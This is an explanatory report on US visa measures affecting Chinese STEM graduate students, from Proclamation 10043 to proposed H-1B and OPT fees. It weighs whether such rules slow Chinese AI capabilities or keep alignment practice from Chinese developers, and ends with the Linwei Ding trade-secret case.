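# US visa restrictions on Chinese STEM students: slowing Chinese AI or withholding safety methods

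## Student visas, returning researchers and what they carry

The current US visa restrictions on Chinese students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) began in 2020, when a presidential proclamation barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the country. Later measures threatened the visas of students already in the US and tried to impose large fees on the permits that let foreign graduates stay and work. The US government says the proclamation is meant to keep sensitive technology, including artificial intelligence, from the Chinese military. Critics say such rules drive away people who would otherwise have worked for American universities and companies.

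Researchers who train in the United States learn to build powerful AI systems, and some also learn to test and control them. Visa restrictions that keep the building skills out of China may also keep out the safety skills, and a badly tested system can do harm far from where it was made.

The United States hosted 254,458 Chinese students in the 2025/26 academic year, including 114,043 graduate students (Childs, 2026, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year*). That total covers every subject, and only some of these students will work on AI.

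### One career and the rules that can end it

Lin, a hypothetical student, has just finished a bachelor's degree in computer science at a Chinese university. She wants a US doctorate and then a job at a company that develops large AI models.

Lin first needs an F visa, the US visa for students. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), Congress created it for genuine students who keep a residence abroad and come temporarily, solely for a full course of study. The law therefore treats Lin as a visitor, even if she hopes to stay. (If she were coming for a year as a visiting researcher, she would use a J visa, which is for exchange visitors.) A consular officer decides her application and can refuse it under Proclamation 10043, issued in 2020. The order bars graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to Chinese entities that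 support military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies. According to Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021), which the university was still updating in August 2024, the government had not published its criteria, and students who were refused visas thought officers were judging applicants by their undergraduate institution. If they were right, the university Lin chose at eighteen may decide her application. The order exempts undergraduates, so it would not have stopped her from coming for her bachelor's degree.

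A visa only gives permission to travel to the United States and ask for admission, as the Congressional Research Service's *The H-1B Visa for Specialty Occupation Workers* (2025) explains. An officer at the airport then decides whether to admit the traveler. Boston University heard of border officers questioning students about matters the proclamation covers, and in some cases turning them back and revoking every valid visa in their passports. Lin faces that check each time she flies back from seeing her parents.

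Visa rules can also affect a student partway through her degree. The proclamation tells the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of people already in the country who fit its description. The United States admits F students for as long as their studies last, but in July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that would replace this with fixed periods. The version proposed a year earlier set a limit of four years, and many doctorates take longer. A federal court blocked the rule on 14 September 2026, the day before it would have taken effect, and the government has appealed (National Law Review, *DHS Proposes Significant New OPT Fees for F-1 Students*, 2026).

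After her doctorate, Lin can stay on under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets someone on a student visa work in their field for a year, or for up to three years after a STEM degree. Her university recommends her, the immigration service issues the work permit, and there is no cap on the number of permits. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are among the largest employers of people on OPT, and almost a third of people on OPT in 2024 had majored in computer science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Optional Practical Training (OPT) for Foreign Students in the United States* (2025). An AI developer can therefore hire Lin soon after she graduates. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed to charge universities up to $100,000 for a student who uses all three years. If that rule takes effect, and her university neither pays nor finds an employer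 who will, her career in the United States may end after her doctorate.

Lin's employer must try to get her an H-1B, the employer-sponsored US work visa for specialised jobs, before her OPT runs out. The visa lasts three years and the employer can renew it for three more. Companies compete for 65,000 new places a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees, and a lottery decides whose petitions the government will consider. Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline* (2026) counts 343,981 eligible registrations in the draw of March 2025 and 120,141 selections, or about 35%. The length of OPT matters because more time allows more draws, and three independent draws at those odds would give Lin about a 72% chance of winning at least once. Since February 2026 the lottery has favoured higher wages. That ought to help someone on an AI developer's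 salary, although Brookings expects the change to hurt people early in their careers. A university post would spare her the lottery, because universities and nonprofit research bodies are exempt from the cap.

Where Lin is when she receives the job offer also matters. A $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers applied mainly to people hired from abroad. Courts have blocked the fee, and the government is appealing. Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again* (2026) notes that graduates who switched from a student visa while in the US could avoid it. If Lin had gone home after graduating and then received the same offer while the fee was in force, her employer could have owed it.

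The H-1B is temporary too. To stay permanently, Lin needs a green card, and for many workers the first step is a certification from the Labor Department. The department recently stopped processing these applications from eight companies, including Microsoft, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026). No country's citizens may receive more than 7% of employment-based green cards in a year, and Brookings estimates that nearly 1.2 million workers and family members are waiting. Some of those workers can keep extending their H-1B status, so the wait does not by itself send Lin home, but it leaves her dependent on an employer and vulnerable to rule changes.

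If she is refused at any of these points, she won't necessarily return to China. Canada and Germany, for instance, have eased their rules for skilled immigrants.

The later argument depends on the difference between two kinds of rule that Lin meets. An entry measure, such as the refusal at the consulate, stops a person from coming to the United States to study or work. A stay measure, such as the proposed charge on OPT, makes it harder for a person already trained in the United States to remain. An officer who refuses Lin a visa at twenty-two keeps her in China with a Chinese bachelor's degree, whereas if a fee pushes her out at twenty-eight, she leaves with an American doctorate and perhaps some years of experience at an AI company.

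Some rules are hard to classify this way. Revoking a visa in the third year of a doctorate removes a student who is only half trained. A stay measure can also work as an entry measure, since applicants who expect no chance of working in the US after their degree may study elsewhere.

### Building skill and safety skill

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, together with the skill and resources needed to build systems that do more. For example, the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), stated in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. If Lin knows how to make agents that can reliably complete hour-long tasks, she has capabilities skill.

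Alignment is harder to define because researchers use the word in ways that are not all consistent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. Much current work therefore has the plainer aim of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Alignment methods are the published techniques for doing this. In one well-known method, training on human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one in each pair. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well on those predictions. Anyone with the papers, a suitable model and enough computing power can try this method.

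Alignment practice is the skill of applying such methods: running evaluations, finding failures, and deciding when a model is fit to release. Suppose Lin's team gives a new model a thousand prompts designed to extract dangerous instructions, and the model refuses 999 of them. That would be an excellent result in most AI research, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains why it should not reassure her. Ordinary AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do, so the one failure is more informative than all the successes. Lin has to work out why that prompt succeeded, try variations on it, and then tell colleagues with a launch date whether they should wait. Understanding how human feedback works is not enough for her to judge when she has searched thoroughly.

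Alignment and capabilities work overlap. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a common usage in which an AI system is aligned if it does what we want, and aligning it means making it better at its tasks. Training on human feedback fits this usage well, since it can make a model both more useful and better behaved. A researcher who takes the method to a new employer therefore also brings some capabilities skill. Searching for failures is easier to distinguish from capabilities work, though a developer who fixes those failures may also end up with a better product.

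Some of what Lin knows is written down, and Chinese developers can get it without her. They can read an American paper the day it appears and run any code released with it. She may also have tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside those who have it and which nobody has fully written down. For example, she may sense early in a training run that something has gone wrong, or distrust a reassuring test result because she once saw a similar one mislead her team. Building AI systems and making them safe both require some tacit knowledge, and visa rules mainly restrict the spread of this kind. If papers and code convey alignment practice well enough, keeping Lin out of the United States does little harm to Chinese safety work. If they don't, people like her may be the main way that practice reaches Chinese developers.

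### The trade-off

A returnee is a Chinese researcher who studied or worked abroad and then took a post in China. If Lin returns, she may take back both her capabilities skill and her alignment practice, and no visa rule can make her leave one behind. If she stays in the United States, she takes neither back, although Chinese developers can still read what she publishes. If she never left China, she lacks whatever American training would have given her, but she may still build Chinese AI with what she learned there.

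A little algebra makes this exact. Let *h* be what Lin would add to Chinese capabilities if she had never left, *g* the extra that American training would give her, and *p* the probability that she would return after it. If the United States admits her, Chinese AI can expect to gain *p*(*h* + *g*). If it refuses her, Chinese AI gains *h*. The refusal slows Chinese AI only when

*p* > *h* / (*h* + *g*).

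Suppose American training doubles what Lin can do, so that *g* equals *h*. Refusing students like her would then hold China back only if more than half of them would have returned after training. If the training adds only a quarter, more than 80% would have to return.

The same inequality applies to alignment practice, though the values of *h* and *g* may be very different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of such students return, that American training doubles their capabilities skill, and that they could have learned only a tenth of their alignment practice in China. Refusing them visas then raises the expected capabilities skill China gains from 0.6*h* to *h*, and cuts the expected alignment practice from 30% of a trained person's to 10%. This is the worst outcome for anyone who wants Chinese AI to be both slower and safer. If 80% return, refusing them reduces both. The familiar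 trade-off, in which the United States slows Chinese AI but makes safety work there less skilled, arises only when refusal has this second effect.

The calculation leaves out both the possibility that a refused student goes to a third country instead of staying in China and the work that Lin would have done for an American developer.

Stay measures change the calculation because Lin already has her training, so *h* and *g* are fixed and the measure acts on *p*. To the extent that it raises *p*, Chinese AI gains both capabilities and alignment practice. There is some evidence that fees would affect whether students stay. *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (Institute for Progress, 2026) reports that foreign students in the think tank's survey were 40–80% less likely to try to stay under fees of that kind. The think tank opposes the proposed OPT charge, and survey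 answers are weaker evidence than later behavior. Students who gave up on the United States also would not all go home.

The first question to ask about any of these rules is therefore whether the person would have returned to China. If Lin would not have returned, refusing her a visa withholds neither capabilities skill nor alignment practice from China, and it may leave China with an engineer it would otherwise have lost. What she would have learned in America matters only if there was some chance of her going back.

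Researchers usually approach the question using the stay rate, the share of foreign students or researchers still in the United States a given number of years later. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share who left, which is an upper limit on the share who returned to China, since some went elsewhere. The rate varies greatly with the group and the number of years chosen. The Congressional Research Service writes that most foreign students return home when they finish their programmes. Yet according to government figures cited by the Institute for Progress, 54% of graduates on F visas use OPT, as do 67% of those with doctorates. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless many people work for a year or two and then leave. The Department of Homeland Security, arguing for its fee, put participation in OPT at only about 20%, because it divided by all enrolled students, including those years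 away from a degree. All these numbers cover every nationality and describe what people do soon after graduation, whereas *p* for Lin depends on where Chinese doctoral graduates in her field are working five or ten years later.

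## What the visa measures do, from Proclamation 10043 to the H-1B and training fees

A visa rule can change where Lin works only if it covers someone in her position and the government can enforce it. As of early December 2026, the government can't enforce the rules aimed at graduates already in the United States, because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has only proposed two of them and a court has struck down a third. Proclamation 10043, which stops people from entering the country, has been in force since June 2020.

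The law explains much of this pattern. The Immigration and Nationality Act lets the president suspend the entry of foreigners whose arrival would harm US interests, and a proclamation under that power can take effect almost at once. President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 on 29 May 2020, and it took effect on 1 June. But this power does not cover people who are already in the country and stay there. To charge them fees or limit how long they can stay, DHS has to publish a draft regulation, consider public comments and then defend the final rule in court, which takes months and may fail.

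### Proclamation 10043

Proclamation 10043 suspends entry on F and J visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers whose field could contribute to military-civil fusion and who have a link to a Chinese entity that "implements or supports" it. The link, past or current, can be funding from the entity, employment or study there, or research done there or on its behalf. The order exempts undergraduates, permanent residents, and the spouses of US citizens.

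Neither condition has a public definition. In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) found that the order does not define "implements" or "supports" and lets the State Department and DHS decide which fields are harmless. They thought the government was unlikely to publish its lists of entities and fields, because the Chinese government could then find ways around them.

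Official descriptions of military-civil fusion differ too. The proclamation defines it as action by or for the Chinese state to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use, which suggests that only some institutions are involved. A State Department document that CSET quotes describes the aim as giving the regime access to any technology within reach of anyone under Chinese jurisdiction. It is hard to think of a Chinese university that this broader description would exclude.

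The field condition gives an AI applicant little protection. CSET looked for an authoritative list of the relevant fields and found none. Chinese planning documents name target technologies ranging from unmanned vehicles and quantum technology to new materials and environmental protection, so CSET guessed that officers would treat every STEM subject as relevant. If they did, Lin's application would depend only on her links.

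The order covers only F and J visas, and CSET judged that researchers on other visas appeared to be unaffected. A consulate that would refuse someone a visa for doctoral study could in principle issue the same person an H-1B if an American employer sponsored her.

Zwetsloot and colleagues report that the State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first four months but did not say how many more revocations or refusals it expected. President Biden then kept the proclamation. In legal guidance updated in August 2024, the University of Massachusetts (2020) still warned that Chinese students who had entered after June 2020 could lose their visas if later information linked them to military-civil fusion. According to the guidance, the risk was higher for people who had attended universities under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and for people with money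 from the China Scholarship Council, which funds study abroad.

### How many students the proclamation stops

CSET estimated that Proclamation 10043 could block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. Officials have not published their criteria, so CSET had to guess which universities the order targets. It chose eleven, all on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which sets strict licensing rules for exports to the organisations it names. Seven are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", civilian universities that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises and that send many of their graduates to state defence companies or the military. The other four include Sichuan University and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications.

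Chinese universities publish reports on what their graduates do next. In 2019 about 86,000 people graduated from the eleven universities, and 8,779 of them went abroad for further study. CSET estimates that 2,847 of those went to the United States.

That last figure is uncertain because four of the universities did not report how many of their graduates had chosen the United States. For those four, CSET assumed 32% of the graduates who went abroad, the average for the other seven. They account for 1,353 of the 2,847, nearly half. The Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics alone accounts for 724, because it reported far more graduates going abroad than any of the others. The total would be about 300 lower if its US share was 19%, as at another Seven Sons university in Nanjing, and about 340 higher if it was 47%, as at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications.

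CSET rounded the figure to 2,850 and treated it as a lower bound, because it leaves out several groups whom officers might also refuse:

- graduates of the eleven universities who worked or studied somewhere else first
- applicants who had worked for a company such as Huawei, or directly for the Chinese government
- applicants with Chinese government scholarships
- graduates of other universities that officers consider suspect

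CSET assumed that these groups add between 150 and 2,150 people a year, which raises its estimate from 2,850 to a range of 3,000 to 5,000. It had little data on any of the groups and describes its confidence as low. Unnamed officials had given the *New York Times* and Reuters the same range in 2020. The bottom of the range therefore comes from university records with some gaps filled in, while the top depends more on judgment.

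The estimate also counts people who never apply because they expect a refusal. CSET thought they might be the majority of those counted, so even a complete record of consular refusals would understate the effect of the order.

US officials preferred to compare the 3,000 to 5,000 figure with all Chinese students in the country, then about 370,000, which makes it around 1%. CSET objected that the order does not apply to undergraduates and that the estimate covers only one year's applicants. It instead used the roughly 18,700 Chinese students who begin STEM graduate programmes in the United States each year, and got 16% to 27%. This probably overstates the share somewhat, since the 2,850 includes graduates going on to study any subject. CSET thought that fewer than half of Chinese master's students were in STEM, though the share is presumably higher among graduates of engineering-focused universities.

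Doctoral students matter most for AI research, and the narrow reading of the order affects fewer people at that level. CSET inferred that about three-quarters of the students from the eleven universities come for master's degrees. A National Science Foundation survey of people who finished US doctorates in 2017 included 5,624 Chinese respondents who had earned their first degree in China. Of these, 546 (10%) had earned it at one of the eleven universities, and nearly all of the 546 were in STEM.

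Some advocates want Proclamation 10043 to cover elite civilian universities such as Tsinghua and Peking University. CSET expected the number of students affected to be much larger if it did. CSET could not estimate the effect on visiting researchers, because it knew of no public source that recorded where the about 48,000 Chinese scholars at US universities in 2018/19 had previously studied or worked.

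### The Pentagon's list of Chinese companies

On 10 June 2026 the Pentagon published an updated list of "Chinese military companies", as a 2021 defence law requires at least once a year. The list has 188 entries, including Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop large AI models. The Pentagon will not do business with a listed company. A company can be listed for contributing to military-civil fusion, a term that Proclamation 10043 leaves vague. Although the list is not a visa rule, Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* (2026) argues that an applicant's ties to a listed company may now lead to a visa denial.

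The Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu because they are affiliated with MIIT, the ministry that also supervises the Seven Sons. Under the law, a research partnership or joint project can count as affiliation, so a company can be listed without selling anything to the army. Chodorow Law Offices points out that some listed companies have few or no military contracts. Alibaba has sued over its inclusion. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case and has appealed.

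If the firm is right, the list matters more to AI applicants than to most others. CSET based its estimate mainly on where people had studied, but the Pentagon list concerns where they have worked. Suppose Lin went to a university that no officer suspects, but was a paid intern at Alibaba the summer before her final year. Prior employment is one of the proclamation's four links, so the internship could be enough for the proclamation to apply to her. The firm also advises people with ties to unlisted companies to ask whether those companies meet any of the Pentagon's criteria, such as being located in a military-civil fusion zone.

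The firm uses "will" in its headline but "may" in its text, and "may" is the safer wording. Its argument is a lawyer's inference from two separate documents, and the State Department has not adopted it as a rule.

### The revocations announced in May 2025

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke visas for Chinese students", including those with connections to the Chinese Communist Party and those "studying in critical fields". He also promised closer scrutiny of future applicants from China and Hong Kong. He did not define "critical fields" or say what counted as a connection, and the word "including" meant that students in neither group could also lose their visas. Unlike Proclamation 10043, the announcement made no exception for undergraduates.

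Rubio needed no proclamation or regulation to revoke visas, because immigration law already lets the State Department do so at its discretion. He also did not have to wait for a student to travel.

Outlook India's *Trump US Visa Rule Struck Down* (2026) explains that a visa governs only entry, while a separate period of admission determines how long a student may remain. If the State Department revoked Lin's visa in the third year of her doctorate, her permission to study would not automatically end that day. However, she would need a new visa to return if she left the country, and US law makes a person deportable once the government has revoked her visa. DHS can also end a student's legal status directly. In 2025 the administration did so suddenly to thousands of international students, and detained and deported many of them, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration proposes $70,000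 fee for int'l students to work in US* (2026).

In August 2025, three months after Rubio's announcement, Trump said the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number enrolled in 2025/26. His remark reversed the tone of the policy but did not change any rules, and consular officers continued to apply Proclamation 10043.

No count of the Chinese students who lost visas under Rubio's announcement appears to be public, and the available figures are too broad to supply one. The thousands of students who lost their legal status in 2025 came from many countries. The figure of over 250,000 revocations under Trump, from a Hindustan Times headline, covers visas of every kind, revoked for reasons that include birth tourism, crime and fraud. The only number specific to Chinese students and researchers is the 1,000 or so revocations of 2020. It is therefore impossible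 to tell whether the announcement removed hardly anyone, a few hundred people, or several thousand.

### The $100,000 fee on workers hired from abroad

Trump again used his power to restrict entry on 19 September 2025, this time for workers of every nationality. Proclamation 10973 required employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for someone outside the United States, with limited exceptions in the national interest. Employers had previously paid typically $2,000 to $5,000 in fees, according to The Korea Times' *Second judge blocks Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B worker visas* (2026).

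Graduates who switched from a student visa to an H-1B inside the country were exempt from the fee because it was a condition of entry. Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government’s Request to Stay Decision* (2026) explains that the worker had to remain in the United States until the immigration service approved the change. If Lin had flown home for a family emergency while her petition was pending, her employer might have owed $100,000. Universities had to pay the fee even though they are exempt from the H-1B lottery, so a university laboratory that wanted to hire a researcher directly from Beijing on an H-1B owed the same amount as Google.

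Opponents sued in three courts:

- **Washington.** The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, and the Association of American Universities lost in December 2025. The judge found that the fee fell within the broad authority over entry that Congress has given the president, according to National Law Review's *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court* (2026). The appeals court agreed to hear the case quickly, but it was still pending at the end of September 2026.
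- **Massachusetts.** Twenty states won on 8 June 2026. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled that the payment was really a tax, which the president cannot impose unless Congress delegates that power to him, and he struck down the policy nationwide. The government kept collecting the fee while it asked the appeals court to suspend his ruling. On 24 July that court refused, because the government had not shown that it was likely to win.
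- **California.** A group of unions, employers and nonprofits won a preliminary order on 30 September 2026. Judge Haywood Gilliam found that the immigration agencies had skipped the public notice and comment that federal law requires before they adopt such a rule.

Trump signed Proclamation 11069 on 18 September 2026, between the first and last of these rulings. It moved the fee's expiry date from 21 September 2026 to 21 September 2027. The California order also covers this extension.

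The government could collect the fee for about ten months, from September 2025 to July 2026. In October the immigration service began approving some petitions without it, although Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* (2026) attributes this to a single law firm, which also reported delays. The government has appealed both rulings against it, and the appeals were unresolved in late October. An employer who hires from China now is taking some risk, because DHS intends to collect the payment if the courts lift their orders, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

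The fee's future depends on which of the two rulings' grounds higher courts accept. If they accept that the fee is a tax, no president can impose a similar fee by proclamation without Congress. If they accept only that the agencies skipped a step, the agencies can complete that step and try again.

### The proposed fees on graduates already in the country

DHS has in effect started a second attempt. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published on 25 August, proposes charging employers $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts against the annual cap. The department relies on a law that lets it recover the full cost of immigration services, and it would share the money with other agencies, including the State Department and the immigration courts. If employers still filled all 85,000 places, the fee would raise about $8.8 billion a year.

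The amount is close to the old one, but the fee would apply to a different set of hires. Because it does not depend on the power over entry, it would also cover graduates who change status inside the country, as Mondaq's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Fee On All Cap-subject H-1B Petitions* (2026) stresses. A company that hired Lin after her doctorate owed nothing under Proclamation 10973 but would owe $103,265 under the proposed rule. Universities had to pay the proclamation's fee when they hired from abroad, but the proposal exempts them, along with nonprofit and government research organisations. It also exempts extensions and moves between employers, so Lin's company would pay only once, and a rival could later hire her without paying the fee.

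A company that recruits from China might owe both fees, but only if DHS finalised the rule and the courts restored the proclamation. DHS would charge the new fee on top of all other payments.

DHS took comments on the H-1B fee until 24 September and had not issued a final rule by early October. A final rule could not affect anyone before the spring 2027 lottery.

A second proposal, from October 2026, would affect students sooner after they graduate. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would charge a university $70,000 the first time it recommends a student for Optional Practical Training (OPT) and $30,000 for each later recommendation, including one for the two-year STEM extension. The university would have to pay before its official could enter the recommendation in the government's student database, and the immigration service would not issue a work permit without the payment. According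 to National Law Review, DHS accepts that universities may pass the cost on to students or employers.

The fee would be charged for each recommendation rather than each job, so Lin could change employers without a new payment. If she used part of her OPT for a summer at an AI company during her doctorate, the rest after graduating, and then the STEM extension, the total would be $130,000 instead of $100,000. DHS expects universities to steer students away from splitting OPT in this way. The proposal would not change Curricular Practical Training, a separate scheme for work that forms part of a course, so students could still take internships under it. DHS also asked for views on a harsher version that would charge the $70,000 again when a student begins OPT after a higher degree.

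If both proposals took effect as written and Lin took a company job on an H-1B after a year of post-graduation OPT, her university would owe $70,000 and her employer $103,265, or $173,265 in all. If she also used the STEM extension, the university would owe another $30,000, bringing the total to $203,265.

DHS's power to charge for OPT in this way is doubtful. *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* (Shen, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that the law allows DHS to recover the cost of its services, but that the department used H-1B charges as its benchmark instead of applying the costing method from its earlier fee rules. The department's stated aims, which include fewer people on OPT and protection for American workers, are unrelated to cost. Shen's objection resembles the reasoning that defeated the $100,000 fee in Massachusetts. It seems stronger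 against the OPT proposal than against the new H-1B fee, because DHS presented the H-1B fee as a way to pay for the immigration system but the OPT fees as a way to combat fraud and protect workers.

DHS accepted comments on the OPT fees until 9 November 2026. For now, a graduate can still start OPT without either charge.

### The four-year limit on student stays

The rule that came closest to taking effect would have ended "duration of status", the open-ended admission that F and J visa holders now receive. It would have admitted them until their programme's end date or for four years, whichever came first. DHS issued the final rule on 17 July 2026, with a start date of 15 September.

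Lin's doctorate might take five or six years, so she would have had to ask immigration officials for more time in her fourth year, with no guarantee of approval. The rule also restricted changes of subject and further degrees at the same level. After finishing her studies or her OPT, she would have had 30 days instead of 60 to leave or arrange a new status, according to NDTV Profit's *Good News For International Students In US* (2026).

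A group of universities, unions and education bodies sued in Massachusetts. Judge F. Dennis Saylor blocked the rule on 14 September, and on 16 November he struck it down entirely. National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026) gives his main reasons. He found that DHS had not shown that a new system was worth its cost, had not properly considered improving the student database it already runs, and had no authority to restrict academic choices in ways unrelated to the purpose of the student visa. DHS had already appealed the September order, and that appeal is pending. DHS cannot enforce the rule unless a higher court changes the November judgment.

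The four-year limit is the hardest of these measures to classify. It would have affected doctoral students who had finished most of their training, so it is closer to a restriction on staying, but some of the students it forced out would have left without a degree.

| Measure | Entry or stay | Whom it reaches | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 (May 2020) | Entry | Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-civil fusion | In force |
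| Rubio's revocations (May 2025) | Both: closer scrutiny of applicants, and removal of students partway through their training | Chinese students, with "critical fields" undefined | No public count of revocations; Trump later welcomed Chinese students |
| Proclamation 10973, $100,000 H-1B fee (September 2025) | Entry | New H-1B workers hired from abroad, including US graduates who had gone home | Two courts have blocked it; appeals unresolved in late October |
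| $103,265 H-1B fee (August 2026) | Mainly stay, but also entry for workers hired from abroad | New H-1B workers at employers subject to the cap | Proposed; comments closed 24 September |
| OPT fees of $70,000 and $30,000 (October 2026) | Stay | Foreign graduates and students who want to work on a student visa | Proposed; comments closed 9 November |
| Four-year limit (July 2026) | Mainly stay | Students and exchange visitors on long programmes | A court struck it down on 16 November; appeal against the earlier order pending |

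## The case for restriction

Supporters of the visa measures make two separate arguments. Those who defend Proclamation 10043, or want a wider ban on Chinese students, argue from national security. Those who defend the H-1B fees argue mainly that cheap foreign labour harms American workers. The security argument is the one that bears on Chinese AI, and it has four steps:

1. Advanced American training in technical fields is a strategic asset.
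2. The Chinese state can force or pay people to hand over what they learn.
3. American officials cannot reliably tell which applicants will do so.
4. The United States should therefore refuse to train anyone from the group that carries the risk.

### How the security argument works

In its 2020 fact sheet on Proclamation 10043, the White House called the United States "the leading innovator of next-generation technologies, including those with military applications". It objected to China building up its military "through access to our Nation's educational and research centers". Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, made a similar argument about AI in a television interview that April, saying that Chinese students could come to America to study Shakespeare and the Federalist Papers but did not need to learn quantum computing and artificial intelligence there.

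The second step concerns the Chinese state. The White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) claims that China is running a "wide-ranging and heavily resourced campaign" to acquire sensitive American technology, partly for its army. According to the fact sheet, China pursues military-civil fusion by "co-option and coercion", and its army uses certain students and researchers to steal secrets. Supporters also point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work. If they are right, Lin's intentions matter very little, because although she may have no wish to help the army, an official could put pressure on her parents, or a state fund could offer to pay for her company.

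This is also why supporters distrust screening. An officer who interviews Lin at twenty-two has to predict how she will respond to threats and offers that might come ten years later.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 5,000 people apply and 50 of them would eventually pass something harmful to the Chinese military. Officers refuse 30 of the 50, and wrongly refuse a tenth of the other 4,950. In total they refuse 525 people and admit 4,475, of whom 20 are dangerous. A complete ban would stop those 20 as well, but it would also refuse another 4,455 harmless people, or about 223 for each dangerous one. Anyone who favours the ban has to believe that one such transfer would harm the United States more than 223 other researchers would benefit it. That may be true if the transfer comes from a weapons designer, but it is much harder to believe of a typical master's student in computer science.

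The argument for restriction is stronger without theft, which the White House mostly wrote about. If Lin finishes her doctorate and goes home, she can use everything she remembers for a Chinese employer without breaking any law. Prosecutors can't stop her, but a consular officer could have prevented this by refusing her a visa. This argument depends on how likely she is to return (*p* in the earlier calculation) and how much her American training adds (*g*). Supporters have tended to cite examples of theft, which are little help in estimating either quantity.

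### Who wants what

Supporters disagree about how many Chinese students pose a risk. In 2020, the White House targeted a fairly small group, people with links to military-civil fusion, and promised that its order would not affect students who came "for legitimate reasons".

Rubio's State Department went further in May 2025, when it threatened to revoke visas, including those of students with Communist Party connections. A spokeswoman said the next day that the United States would not tolerate the party exploiting American universities or stealing research to increase its military power. The party has about 100 million members, so many Chinese families have some connection to it.

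In March 2025, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, pressed six universities, including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, for details of their Chinese students' earlier universities, funding and research. In his letters, he called the student visa system a "Trojan horse" for Beijing. His committee can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor.

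The SECURE CAMPUS Act, which Cotton announced with two other Republicans in May 2020, would have denied Chinese citizens visas for graduate or postgraduate work in STEM. It exempted people from Hong Kong and Taiwan and members of persecuted minorities, and it did not apply to undergraduates. The bill expired at the end of that Congress without a vote in either chamber.

Representative Riley Moore, a West Virginia Republican, wants the broadest ban. The stated purpose of his bill, the *Stop CCP VISAs Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025), is "to prohibit the admission of Chinese nationals as nonimmigrant students". Under the bill, no Chinese national could get a visa "for the purpose of conducting research or pursuing a course of study", Adams (2025) reports in *W.Va. Lawmaker Aims to Ban Chinese Nationals From Student Visas*. That wording covers every subject and level, so it would keep out a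 first-year history student as well as Lin.

Moore introduced the bill on 14 March 2025, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee the same day. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, lists 15 sponsors, all Republicans. The Senate has an identical bill, S. 1086, according to LegiPlex's *Stop CCP VISAs Act of 2025*. The House had taken no further action by June 2026, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

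*Congressman Moore Introduces Stop CCP VISAs Act* (Office of Congressman Riley Moore, 2025) cites several cases of Chinese students spying on the US military or stealing technology from American companies. Moore compared China with the Soviet Union: "I don't remember us having 300,000 Soviets studying here during the Cold War". The comparison shows that hosting a rival's students on this scale is new, but not that it has harmed the United States. Moore also told NTD that nearly 300,000 Chinese nationals come on student visas every year (*House Republicans Introduce Legislation to Ban Chinese Nationals From Obtaining US Student*, 2025). That is roughly how many have been enrolled at one time, and far fewer arrive each year.

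### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented case of AI theft by someone who first came to study is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who arrived in 2010 for a master's degree. He worked for several Silicon Valley companies, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021.

In May 2022 Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account, and continued for about a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models. The first indictment covered more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000.

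Ding was meanwhile discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated that November, which mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Later that year he applied to a Chinese government-backed programme that funds technology talent. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

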